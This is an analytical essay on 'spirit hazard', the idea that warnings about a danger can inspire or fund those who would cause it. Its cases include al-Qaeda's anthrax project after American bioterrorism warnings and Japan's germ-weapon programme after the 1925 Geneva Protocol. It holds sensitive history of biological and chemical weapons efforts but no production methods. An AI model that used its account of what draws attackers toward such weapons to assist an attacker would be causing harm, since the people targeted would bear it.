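# Spirit hazard: how publicising a risk can inspire or empower people to cause it

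## What spirit hazard means and how it differs from dangerous instructions

Spirit hazard is the risk created when a harmful attitude toward a piece of information becomes normal within a group that could act on it. Warnings and publicity about a danger can make some people more willing to cause it, or bring them money and skills that help them cause it, even when nobody explains the method. For example, a government that often talks about one kind of weapon may interest an enemy in that weapon, and a newspaper that reports an attack at length may prompt another attack.

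The term "spirit hazard" is obscure. It comes from a short 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. The worry it describes is much older, and much of the writing on it uses vocabulary that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2011.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left out false information because its dangers are obvious, as when someone believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe, and he wanted to catalogue the less familiar ways in which true information does harm. The paper names possible harms but doesn't try to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

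Some of Bostrom's types concern the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea without a detailed specification. His example is the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A successful test has a similar effect, since everyone else learns from it that the technology is possible and that their own efforts could succeed.

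An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already known. Bostrom explains that an adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find the one that would serve best. If public discussion keeps returning to attacks with viruses, the adversary learns that viruses deserve a closer look than conventional explosives. So the better defenders become at identifying their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

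A norm hazard is a risk that information changes what people expect of one another and so weakens a useful social norm. An official who believes that her colleagues are honest probably does best by being honest too. An accurate report that most of them take bribes may persuade her that refusing them is foolish, and if enough officials conclude the same, corruption increases. An evocation hazard is a risk that comes from how information is presented. A graphic retelling of a killing may stir a reader who would not be moved by a two-line police notice of the same facts.

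The term "direct information hazard" is used here for the part of the danger that lies in the content itself, in data or instructions that make an act feasible. Michael Aird, who summarised Bostrom's types for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2020, mentions the same phrase as a possible name for something different: knowledge that hurts the person who has it, such as a spoiler for a film they wanted to enjoy.

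### The post and its formula

A pseudonymous user, brb243, posted "Introducing spirit hazards" on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 May 2022, according to the forum's *Information hazard* topic page. The post drew little notice (the page shows nine points and two comments), and the term has had little use since. General web searches find the post and copies of it, but no later work that adopts the term. brb243 stated that the aim was "to inspire rather than to provide accurate definitions", so it would be unfair to treat every phrase as carefully chosen. But the post does contain a definition and a formula, and the formula is useful partly because its faults are easy to see.

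The definition is the one at the head of this section: a harmful attitude toward some information becomes normal in a group, and a risk follows. The formula gives the size of that risk:

spirit hazard = harm per unit of resources × resources available × probability of use

Harm per unit of resources is the most damage a group could do with the information for each dollar spent. Multiplying this by the resources the group's decision-makers control gives what brb243 calls the group's power to harm. Multiplying that power by the probability that the decision-makers use the information gives the expected harm.

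brb243 measures harm in DALYs, or disability-adjusted life years, a unit from public health. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. A person who dies thirty years early accounts for about thirty of them, and a year spent with an injury counts as some fraction of one, according to how bad the injury is.

The post uses landmines as its example. Suppose that someone with $100,000 could use information about making landmines to cause at most 10,000 DALYs, or 0.1 DALYs per dollar. A group whose leaders have $10,000 to spend then has the power to cause 1,000 DALYs. If they are 10% likely to go ahead, the spirit hazard is 100 DALYs. brb243 next reduces the budget to $1,000, and then also reduces the probability to 1% by supposing that the leaders have come to understand safety better.

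| Budget | Power to harm | Probability of use | Spirit hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 DALYs | 10% | 100 DALYs |
| $1,000 | 100 DALYs | 10% | 10 DALYs |
| $1,000 | 100 DALYs | 1% | 1 DALY |

The middle row of brb243's post contains a slip. It says that with $1,000 the group "can cause" only 10 DALYs. By the post's own formula, the group can cause 100, and 10 is the expected harm after multiplying by the 10% probability. The slip doesn't affect the final answer, but it confuses what a group is able to do with what it is likely to do, which the formula is meant to separate.

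The formula also treats harm as proportional to money. This works well enough for landmines, since ten times the budget buys roughly ten times the mines, but it works badly for other weapons. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out that even with perfect knowledge only large, state-like actors could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. For a group with $10,000, the harm per dollar of a nuclear blueprint is zero, whatever it might be for a state. Harm per unit of resources therefore depends on both the information and the group, and can't be judged from the document alone. Lewis and colleagues likewise note that a piece of biological information may be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in the hands of a would-be bioterrorist.

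### A dangerous group and a dangerous message

A larger difficulty is that the definition describes a change, in which an attitude becomes normal, while the formula measures only how dangerous a group already is. A violent and well-funded organisation therefore gets a high score even if nobody has told it anything.

Someone deciding whether to publish a warning needs to know how much it would change the spirit hazard. Suppose two groups each have $10,000 and know how to make landmines. The first has thought about using them for years and is 10% likely to do it, so its spirit hazard is 100 DALYs. The second has never considered the idea and is 0.1% likely to do it, so its spirit hazard is 1 DALY. Both then read a newspaper article about the danger of landmines. The article doesn't change the first group's knowledge or motivation, so its spirit hazard stays at 100 DALYs. The second group becomes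 interested, and its probability rises to 2%, or 20 DALYs. The article has added 19 DALYs of expected harm, all of it through the second group, even though the first is still five times as dangerous.

The harm from giving a message to one group is the product of the three factors after the message minus their product before it. The harm from publishing is the sum of those differences over every group that hears the message. The sum can be negative, which means the message has made everyone safer. For example, a warning may frighten a funder away or convince some members of a group that the whole plan is mad.

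The discussion under the post did not settle which reading brb243 had in mind. A commenter asked whether spirit hazard was just information hazard adjusted for a group's *propensity* to do harm. brb243 agreed that this might be a better interpretation, but restated it as adding the audience's *capacity* to do harm, which is a different factor. Both versions describe the audience as it already is. Later in the same reply, though, brb243 wrote that spirit hazard can "make" bad actors by empowering or inspiring them, which means changing the audience. This second reading is more useful for thinking about publicity.

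### What a message can change

On that reading, a message can do harm through any of the three factors.

Instructions raise the harm that each unit of resources can do, which is the direct information hazard. If a better design doubles the damage per dollar, the landmine group's expected harm rises from 100 to 200 DALYs, even though its budget and intentions are unchanged. Lewis and colleagues add that information can substitute for other resources, so a method that avoids an expensive step most helps people who could not afford that step. They also count only what the information adds to what is already widely available. A manual that repeats a library book therefore adds very little direct information hazard, though it may still increase a reader's enthusiasm.

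Publicising a risk can empower people by bringing them more resources. brb243 was thinking in part of the effective altruism movement, which gives funding, skills and contacts to people who work on dangerous technologies. Whether that support reduces harm or adds to it depends on what those people want. The same could happen wherever alarm about a risk leads to more funding. For example, a ministry that hears about a new weapon may pay for a laboratory to study defences against it, and a later minister could use the laboratory's staff and equipment for another purpose.

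Inspiration raises the probability of use, even if the audience learns nothing practical, because the act comes to look effective, impressive, or like something that serious people in their position do. Lewis and colleagues cite al-Qaeda, which they believe started its own programme because of American concern about bioterrorism.

Because the factors multiply, a change in one matters in proportion to the others. A message that doubled all three would multiply the expected harm by eight. Inspiring a group with no money and no way to get any adds almost no expected harm, at least at first. By contrast, a national laboratory able to cause a million DALYs, with a one in ten thousand chance of ever doing so, has an expected harm of 100 DALYs, the same as the landmine group. If a shift in official thinking raised that chance to two in ten thousand, the expected harm would rise by another 100 DALYs.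 A tiny change in willingness therefore matters a great deal for such a laboratory, while technical instructions would hardly matter because it can work most things out for itself.

That is probably the best argument for taking the idea seriously, but it also shows why evidence for it is so hard to get. No method can distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one of two in ten thousand at a single institution, either before or after the fact. Researchers can hope to see the effect of inspiration only where the acts are common enough to count, or where someone who committed one wrote down why.

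The three factors also affect one another, which the formula does not show. A leader who becomes interested in a weapon will usually find money for it, so inspiration leads to resources within a year or two. News that a method is cheap may attract people who would never have considered an expensive one. The formula is useful for sorting the effects of a message, but I doubt anyone could fill in the numbers for a real case.

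### Does the term add anything?

Much of what brb243 calls inspiration already fits Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard, which covers any case where drawing attention to something raises the risk. But when Bostrom explains how this happens, he assumes an adversary who already wants to do harm and is looking for the best way, so that publicity shortens the search. He does not explain how people who had no wish to do harm come to want to.

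In a passage on government databases, Bostrom worries that a worse government elsewhere might see such a system as "an inspiring precedent", which he links to idea and attention hazards. He adds that the government might also see it as a justification for building its own, which he links to norm hazards. So he had noticed that an example can both inspire and excuse, and he thought his existing types of hazard covered this.

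Norm hazards cover the excusing fairly well. A state that believes its rivals have given up a weapon has a reason to do without it. If it learns that they are building the weapon after all, it may start to see itself as the only one holding back, like the one official who takes no bribes. Bostrom also describes how a group can settle on a course of action without good evidence. Hundreds of drivers heading to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs, and each has a two-thirds chance of remembering the correct direction. The first two turn right. The third remembers that the way is left, but trusts two strangers over one hazy memory and turns right too, and everyone behind follows. By Bostrom's reckoning, there is a one-in-nine chance that the whole crowd gets lost. An attitude to a weapon could plausibly spread through an institution in the same way, with each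 new member taking the interest of earlier ones as a sign that they knew something.

The closest precursor to brb243's idea is a simpler typology published on the same forum two years earlier. Bradshaw (2020), in *Information Hazards: A Very Simple Typology*, separated capability hazards, which give people new or better means of doing harm, from mindset hazards, in which true information combines with someone's other beliefs or biases and motivates them to act badly. This is very nearly the distinction between instructions and inspiration, though Bradshaw conceded that the line is not always clear. He also noticed that claims about mindset hazards tend to start arguments, because whoever makes one asserts both that the information is true and that the resulting acts are bad, and the people who act on it will deny that the acts are bad. The phrase "harmful attitude" in brb243's definition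 invites the same argument, since a defence ministry that starts a weapons programme after hearing a rival's warnings will call its attitude prudent.

Spirit hazard includes two things that attention, norm and mindset hazards do not. One is empowerment, through the money, staff and contacts that publicity brings to a field.

Bostrom and Bradshaw both consider only true information, but a false warning can also inspire people. Officials who want to be heard may overstate how easily a small group could make some weapon. The group's decision depends on how much harm it believes the weapon would cause for the money, while the outcome depends on how much harm the weapon would actually cause. An exaggerated warning can therefore make a group more likely to attempt an attack that then fails. It might even do some good by drawing a group away from a cruder method that would have worked.

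Spirit hazard is a modest addition, better thought of as a way to account for risk than as a newly discovered kind of danger. It puts content, means and willingness into one expression, which makes it harder to check a message for dangerous details and forget about means and willingness.

### Ideas and details

Most of the danger may lie in a general idea rather than in detailed instructions, so discussing a risk in general terms is not necessarily safe. To misuse a discovery, someone first has to see that it could serve as a weapon and then has to work out how. Sometimes the second step is routine for anyone with the right training, but almost nobody would have thought of the first. Publishing the idea then gives away the hard part, even with every detail removed. Even a hint that some neglected area deserves more worry may lead people to look there.

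Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to share. That piece might be a broad innovation, or it might be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can seldom write down. If it is tacit knowledge, announcing the idea gives away much less. The risk also depends on who might misuse the idea. If the only likely adversaries are few and highly capable, they have probably already thought of anything obvious. But when there are many unsophisticated adversaries, most of them may never think of an idea on their own, even if it looks obvious to an expert.

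Lewis and colleagues describe two cases, one where the concern was mainly about an idea and one where it was about data. In the first, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported in 2001 that a mousepox virus they had altered killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary kind. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone would apply the same approach to smallpox. They worried mostly about the general lesson. Defenders of publication replied that other scientists might otherwise produce the same result by accident, and some experts thought the paper had done a service by showing that vaccines alone would not be enough. Lewis and colleagues judge that this insight would give someone much more of what they needed to cause harm than the data in the other case.

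In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin which, they believed, no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to obtain the toxin. This dealt with the data hazard, but they still publicised the alarming claim that a poison existed without an antidote. Withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories finally received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

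Secrecy can also attract interest. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about late, public arguments over whether to release a result, which draw attention to it and let bad actors learn which approaches experts fear. An author who leaves out a method and publicises the omission may reduce the harm a reader can do per dollar but make the reader more likely to try.

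"Instructions" and "inspiration" name effects, so one sentence can have both. "This could be made into a weapon" tells a capable reader where to look and may also make that reader want to look. Anyone who claims that a warning caused harm through inspiration alone has to show that the people who heard it wanted something new afterwards, and had not simply learned something they could use.

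## Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons after American warnings

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about them. People who plan attacks rarely record where an idea came from, so this is unusually direct evidence that warnings can inspire the people they are about. But it is one sentence by one man, and it does not establish which warnings he meant or what al-Qaeda would have done without them.

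### From Tokyo to Kandahar

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult had also spent about four years trying to make biological weapons. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg reports in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that the cult never obtained a virulent strain of the bacteria it wanted.

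American officials often warned about chemical and biological terrorism in these years. On 16 November 1997, Secretary of Defense William Cohen appeared on ABC television with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Leitenberg considers this greatly exaggerated. He estimates that a much larger quantity released over a city would kill between zero and 95,000 people, depending on the weather and other conditions.

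The immediate cause of the broadcast was a dispute with Iraq, which was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Nine days later, Cohen opened a Pentagon briefing with Iraq's chemical and biological programme, according to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *Proliferation* (1997). He seemed pleased with the publicity. He told reporters that people now knew how little anthrax it took to kill someone, and he credited Saddam Hussein with "enlightening the world to the problem", according to *Saddam's One Reason DoD Boosts Counterproliferation Push*, an article from DVIDS, the American military's media service.

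In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing hundreds of people. That December bin Laden told an interviewer from *Time* that acquiring weapons of mass destruction to defend Muslims was a religious duty. Al-Zawahiri sent his message to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, on 15 April 1999, and in May the two men started a chemical and biological weapons project code-named "Yogurt". The proposed budget was $2,000 to $4,000, according to History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), and the work began with foreign medical journals. The first efforts seem to have been on a nerve gas rather than germs, and Leitenberg notes that after several months al-Zawahiri dismissed them as "wasted effort and money".

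Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, was also looking for a disease-causing strain of anthrax for the group. He didn't find one, complained that he was short of money, and lost his role in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in biology, replaced him and spent several months of 2001 at a laboratory near Kandahar. Leitenberg concludes that Sufaat had no disease-causing strain either, and that the laboratory was probably not yet working when American forces overran it at the end of 2001. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

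In other accounts, al-Qaeda made more progress. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the American invasion stopped them, although she later refers more cautiously to work that Sufaat "described as successful". In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence relayed reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed agent, probably anthrax, but questioned their reliability. General Tommy Franks, whose forces had examined more than 110 sites in Afghanistan, said in February 2002 that they had found evidence that al-Qaeda wanted such weapons, but no evidence that it had been able to make one.

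### The computers from Kabul

The message came to light because Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two second-hand computers in Kabul for $1,100, after losing his laptop while covering the war against the Taliban. According to his article in *The Atlantic*, which ArtsJournal (2004) quotes, someone had stolen the computers from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November 2001, the night before Kabul fell, and al-Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop.

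The story of the theft depends on the word of whoever sold the machines, but much of their content would have been odd to forge. In one passage that History News Network reproduces, al-Zawahiri demands that a subordinate explain a $756 mobile-phone invoice when he had mentioned only $300 in communication expenses, and asks why he is renovating a computer without permission.

In the April message al-Zawahiri told Atef that he had read most of a book about these weapons. He wrote that the enemy had begun thinking about them before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that people could make them "simply with easily available materials". He believed that the weapons were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against. He advised finding a specialist, which he thought would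 be the fastest and cheapest way to proceed, and attached a list of scientific articles and books he had found through the book.

Al-Qaeda therefore got both inspiration and direct information from the start. It learnt from the warnings, by his account, that the subject was worth studying, and al-Zawahiri learnt from the book where to study it. A find in December 2001 fits the same pattern. Searchers at a training camp near Kandahar recovered 11 books and 21 journal papers on pathogens and biological weapons, nearly all from the 1950s and 1960s. Leitenberg judges that half the books were too general to be of much practical help, though some of the other material could have been useful. Scientific libraries had held such papers for decades, but al-Qaeda only became interested in them in the late 1990s.

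### Leitenberg's case against the warnings

Leitenberg's later chapter, *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, argues that al-Qaeda acted because of "severely overheated discussion" in the United States about the imminent danger of bioterrorism. He writes that officials and experts in effect explained to terrorists why biological weapons would suit them. If a terrorist group ever uses such weapons successfully, he argues, those who spread the alarm will bear much of the blame. He compares this with nuclear terrorism, about which the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins said, "We invented nuclear terror."

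Jenkins's remark is an analogy and doesn't bear on what happened in Afghanistan. For that, Leitenberg relies on al-Zawahiri's sentence, which supports him quite well. Al-Zawahiri repeated the specific claim that these weapons were easy to make, and said it was this claim, rather than just Americans' fear of the weapons, that had caught al-Qaeda's attention.

The link to Cohen is much weaker. In the 2005 monograph, Leitenberg writes that other information indicates it, but al-Zawahiri named nobody and wrote of concerns that the enemy had expressed "repeatedly". The content doesn't match very well either. Cohen used the sugar to show how many people a small quantity could kill, while al-Zawahiri remembered warnings about how simple the weapons were to produce.

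Other American statements come closer. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described chemical and biological agents as relatively easy to obtain and added that users "do not need access to large and expensive facilities". Richard Danzig, who served as Secretary of the Navy, called biological weapons "so potent and so cheap" in papers of 1997 and 1999. Leitenberg quotes both as examples of oversimplification. There is no sign that al-Zawahiri read either statement, and he may simply have picked up a theme that many officials and journalists were repeating. A photograph of Cohen with his bag of sugar also allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. If so, somebody there had seen it, but that doesn't show that it prompted al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons.

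The dates are also a problem. In his later chapter, Leitenberg dates al-Qaeda's effort to 1997–2001, and in the monograph he dates its start to 1997–98. Cohen spoke in mid-November 1997. If the effort began that year, it either was already under way before the broadcast or started within about six weeks of it. But elsewhere in the monograph, Leitenberg writes that al-Qaeda had been seeking anthrax for two or three years before November 2001, which suggests a start in late 1998 or 1999 and agrees with the captured files. On that dating, the broadcast came about a year and a half before the effort began, and al-Qaeda could have heard many other warnings in between.

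This weakens the broader argument less, because Leitenberg traces American exaggeration of the biological threat back to 1986, two years before al-Qaeda existed. Warnings of some kind therefore preceded the programme, whichever date is right. But it is harder to test whether they caused it, because warnings that went on for more than a decade can't by themselves explain why al-Qaeda responded in 1999 and not in 1993.

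### The Tokyo attack as a rival explanation

George Tenet, who directed the CIA from 1997 to 2004, wrote in his memoir that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Tokyo attack. If he was right, the attack inspired the group's interest, and the warnings at most encouraged it. His account carries some weight because he had access to intelligence that outsiders did not, but his public statements on the subject were imprecise. In February 2002 he told the Senate that bin Laden had been "pursuing" a sophisticated biological weapons research programme, and a year later that bin Laden had a sophisticated capability. Leitenberg points out that the second statement implies much more than the first, though he accepts that the captured documents help to explain why officials came to think the programme was more advanced than they had expected.

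Tenet and al-Zawahiri may both have been right, because they were explaining slightly different things. Tenet was referring to weapons of mass destruction in general, while al-Zawahiri was referring to "these weapons", which Leitenberg takes to mean biological ones. A passage from Peter Bergen's book on bin Laden, reproduced on the website 911plus, interprets the same words as chemical and biological weapons. If that wider reading is right, the two accounts are harder to reconcile, because the 1995 chemical attack in Tokyo was known worldwide and al-Qaeda would hardly have needed American officials to tell it that such weapons existed.

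The attack is also hard to separate from the warnings, because officials used it to support them. In September 1998 Cohen cited Aum Shinrikyo as proof that the threat was real. Anyone in Afghanistan who followed American news would have heard about the Tokyo attack from the officials issuing the warnings, probably without learning that the cult's biological work had failed.

Neither explanation covers the earliest sign of al-Qaeda's interest. A defector, Jamal al-Fadl, testified in a New York court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994, before the Tokyo attack and well before Cohen's broadcast. Harmouch gives the price as $1.5 million. Al-Fadl never saw the material, so the details are uncertain. But if his testimony is broadly correct, al-Qaeda's leaders already wanted a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, and later warnings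 could at most have directed them to a different one. The warnings would then be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because they would have helped people who already wanted to do harm.

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders began working on biological agents in 1990, before most of the American warnings that Leitenberg objects to. A determined group could evidently get the idea without much help from such warnings.

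### How far to trust al-Zawahiri's explanation

The message was private, which is a good reason to take it seriously. Al-Zawahiri might have blamed the Americans in a public statement for the sake of propaganda, but he had no obvious reason to do so in a note to Atef.

He did have a reason to make the weapons sound attractive, because he was arguing for a project and asking a colleague to help with it. The enemy's fear helped his case by suggesting that people with access to secret knowledge took the weapons seriously. He might well have used the same argument if he had become interested for other reasons, such as a book or the news from Tokyo. People are also often wrong about where they first got an idea, even when they have no motive to mislead.

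He probably meant that al-Qaeda hadn't thought of these weapons as a realistic option for a group like itself. That would fit the concern he attributed to the enemy, which was about how easy the weapons were to make. He can't have meant literally that al-Qaeda had been unaware of them, because as a trained surgeon he must have known that disease could serve as a weapon.

The word "enemy" is also imprecise. In the sentence about the period before the First World War, it can hardly mean American officials of the 1990s and seems to refer to Western countries generally. If he meant the same thing in the next sentence, the people who drew al-Qaeda's attention to these weapons could have included journalists, scientists and whoever wrote the books he was reading.

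The message is fairly good evidence that Western talk about biological weapons raised their standing with at least one of al-Qaeda's leaders, but poor evidence that there would have been no programme without that talk. Showing that would require knowing how al-Zawahiri would have reacted to the same books and the same attack in Tokyo if American officials had kept quiet, which no captured file can establish.

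### A more willing group with little capability

The warnings seem to have mainly affected one of the three factors, the probability of use. By 1999 al-Qaeda's leaders were willing to try to make a biological weapon, and they probably would have used one if they had succeeded.

Al-Qaeda committed very few resources to biological weapons at first. The proposed budget of up to $4,000 was less than a three-hundredth of the reported price of the uranium. Each dollar would also have added almost nothing to the harm al-Qaeda could do, because without a dangerous strain, spending more on the laboratory would not have produced a usable weapon. The spirit hazard was small in the short term because a high probability of use was multiplied by almost no capability.

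Even so, the added willingness could be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the warnings raised the chance of a serious attempt from 5% to 50%, and that any attempt had a 1% chance of producing a usable weapon. The chance that al-Qaeda would end up with one would then have risen tenfold, from one in 2,000 to one in 200, though any attempt would still almost certainly have failed. Willingness also led al-Qaeda to recruit people and acquire equipment. Within about two years of the message, it had employed a microbiologist with a doctorate, replaced him, and set up a laboratory. It might have gone on failing, as Aum did with far more money, but the invasion of Afghanistan ended the work before that became clear.

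The alarm brought far more money to American laboratories than to al-Qaeda. In his later chapter, Leitenberg counts $64 billion in federal spending on biological defence since the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. He argues that this growth has made biological weapons more likely to spread. If so, the fear of an attack has empowered people who could one day carry one out. The anthrax letters illustrate the concern, since the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist, had sent them. But they don't show that the spending was to blame, because Ivins had worked at his institute for decades, since long before the spending increased.

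### Did the false claim of ease do the work?

Al-Zawahiri said the enemy believed that ordinary materials were enough to make these weapons. That belief was badly misleading, since Aum failed to make them even with money, scientists and four years to work. Leitenberg describes how Iraq also failed in its early attempts during the 1970s, even though it had the resources of a state.

The error plausibly mattered. A group with a few thousand dollars has little reason to begin a project that it believes requires a national laboratory. If officials had said that biological weapons were deadly but extremely difficult to make, al-Zawahiri might still have admired the weapons, but he would have had a much weaker argument to put to Atef. The belief that they were easy to make may also explain why the first budget was so small.

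Still, he can't have believed the claim entirely, since in the same message he recommended hiring a specialist. The false claim probably helped to make an attempt look feasible, but he also gave other reasons for his interest, above all the weapons' destructive power. The message doesn't show which reason mattered most.

The exaggeration also does not seem to have done much good by drawing al-Qaeda away from methods that worked. Al-Qaeda bombed the embassies a few months before al-Zawahiri wrote to Atef, and it prepared the attacks of 11 September 2001 while running the anthrax project, whose $4,000 budget was too small to distract it.

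### What jihadist groups have attempted since 2001

The warnings grew stronger after 2001. In June 2003 the American government told the United Nations that there was a "high probability" of an al-Qaeda attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within two years. No such attack came, and by September 2026 no jihadist group had caused mass casualties with a biological weapon.

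These groups have had more success with chemicals, though not much. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions, not the chlorine, caused the deaths. The Islamic State, which at its height had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, used chlorine dozens of times in Iraq and Syria. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, at low concentrations. Several people with jihadist links have tried to make ricin, a plant toxin, including in cases that led to arrests in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025. None carried out an attack with it.

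Reports of these plots often make them sound more advanced than they were. Harmouch describes the British case as the discovery of a toxin laboratory. Leitenberg reports that government scientists found no ricin there, but that an official misunderstood or confused their results and told the police and press that they had found traces. The two also disagree about a 2004 plot in Jordan. Harmouch says it involved 20 tons of industrial toxins, while Leitenberg says it involved 20 tons of high explosives, which would have destroyed the cyanide that the plotters meant to add.

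Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy, credits American counterterrorism with preventing a successful attack, and warns that the pressure has eased since American forces left Afghanistan. Counterterrorism surely disrupted al-Qaeda, but the difficulty of making such weapons was probably also a large part of the explanation, since the Islamic State held cities for years and still produced only crude chemical weapons. Harmouch expects cheaper biological tools and artificial intelligence to reduce that difficulty. The evidence so far concerns conventional attacks. In a study published in July 2026, former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, said the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but they described no work on weapons of mass destruction.

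Al-Qaeda has remained interested in biological weapons since its programme ended. In a book published in July 2023, Saif al-Adel, its de facto leader, argued that only possessing weapons of mass destruction could deter America, Europe and Russia. Other senior figures have presented such weapons as retaliation for Western conduct in war. Harmouch shows that al-Qaeda's writers have also dwelt on COVID-19, which they said had ruined the economies of major nations. In these passages, al-Qaeda's leaders and writers cite their enemies' actions and losses, and no longer their enemies' stated fears.

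## Warnings and bans that helped start weapons programmes, 1925–1942

Unlike al-Qaeda, a state usually already has laboratories, trained scientists and an army, so a small increase in official interest can start a serious programme. Between 1925 and 1942, influential people in Japan, Britain and the United States learned of a danger, and each country went on to build the weapon concerned.

News of a warning or ban can encourage a weapons programme in two ways. A government may think a weapon is worth having because other countries fear it or have banned it, or it may become afraid that a rival will get the weapon first. If the rival turns out to have nothing, a government that was only afraid should lose interest, but one that thinks the weapon is worth having has no such reason to stop.

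### Ishii Shiro and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibits the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods" in war. Governments included germs at Poland's suggestion, which made the Protocol the first international agreement to treat biological weapons as a separate category, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. The Protocol did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling the weapons (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Many signatories also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they promised only not to use such weapons first.

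Ishii Shiro, a Japanese army doctor, founded his country's germ weapons programme. Its best-known branch, Unit 731, experimented on prisoners and spread disease in Chinese cities. Historians have often linked his interest in germ weapons to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use, but they describe his reasoning differently. In the popular version, he concluded that germ weapons must be very powerful, or nobody would have bothered to ban them. *The Tyranny of Experts* (Nordmann, 2008), a dissertation on why states started such programmes, gives another version, drawing on the historians Jeanne Guillemin and Sheldon Harris. By this account, Ishii began lobbying in about 1927 because he expected most countries to obey the ban, which would leave them with neither germ weapons nor defences against them. Japan could then gain an advantage by ignoring it.

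The treaty did little to promote germ weapons, though in the popular version of the story the ban advertised them. Its preamble, in the text kept by "The World and Japan" Database, a Japanese collection of diplomatic documents, bases the ban on the civilised world's condemnation of gas and makes no claim about how well germs would work. The version from Guillemin and Harris is close to a norm hazard in reverse, because Ishii wanted to break the ban in the expectation that everyone else would obey it.

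The evidence for either version is thin. Ishii was apparently influenced by a report on the Geneva agreement, written by another army physician, First Lieutenant Harada. Nordmann notes that the report seems not to have survived and that nobody has explained how it influenced Ishii. According to Harris, no one else in the Japanese government paid attention to the report.

Ishii also used an argument that contradicts the idea that other countries would obey the ban. In 1928 he left for a two-year tour of Europe and North America, partly at his own expense. When he returned, he proposed a research unit on the grounds that Western powers were developing germ weapons programmes of their own, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Unit 731*, a general reference article and not a strong source. He may have changed his mind abroad, or he may have been collecting reasons for something he already wanted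 to do. He also saw that germ weapons suited a country short of iron, and he wanted to raise the standing of army doctors. He had so many reasons that he would probably have continued even if one of them had been missing.

Ishii could easily have got the idea elsewhere. German agents had infected horses and other animals during the First World War, and *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)* (Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues, 2024) concludes that this sabotage, and the allegations about it, made the great powers more interested in germ weapons. Germany's success with chlorine at Ypres had also impressed Colonel Koizumi Chikahiko, one of Ishii's main supporters, who then joined a secret committee on poison gas in 1915, ten years before the Protocol.

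*Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* records that the army opened its first laboratory for this work in 1932, on Ishii's initiative. This was seven years after the Protocol was signed and a year after Japan invaded Manchuria. Without the Protocol, Ishii would have had one fewer argument, but he would probably still have got his laboratory, perhaps a little later, because he was ambitious, had a patron and served in an increasingly aggressive army.

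The ban didn't prevent Japan's biological attacks on Chinese cities. Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s, so the attacks violated the treaty's purpose more clearly than any legal duty. Nordmann lists seven countries that pursued biological weapons between the wars, and five of them had ratified the Protocol. Zanders nevertheless credits it with making these weapons illegitimate, which prepared the way for later treaties that banned them altogether. Even if the Protocol did encourage Ishii, the world might not have been safer without it.

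### Wickham Steed's secret documents

In July 1934 the British monthly *The Nineteenth Century and After* published an article by Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*. Steed claimed to have papers from a secret "air gas attack" department of the German War Office. The papers described German agents releasing harmless bacteria around underground railway stations in Paris and measuring how far the bacteria spread. They also mentioned tests in London. The apparent aim was to find out whether germs dropped from aircraft could reach people sheltering below ground. According to Steed, one of the Paris tests took place at the Place de la Concorde on the afternoon of 18 August 1933.

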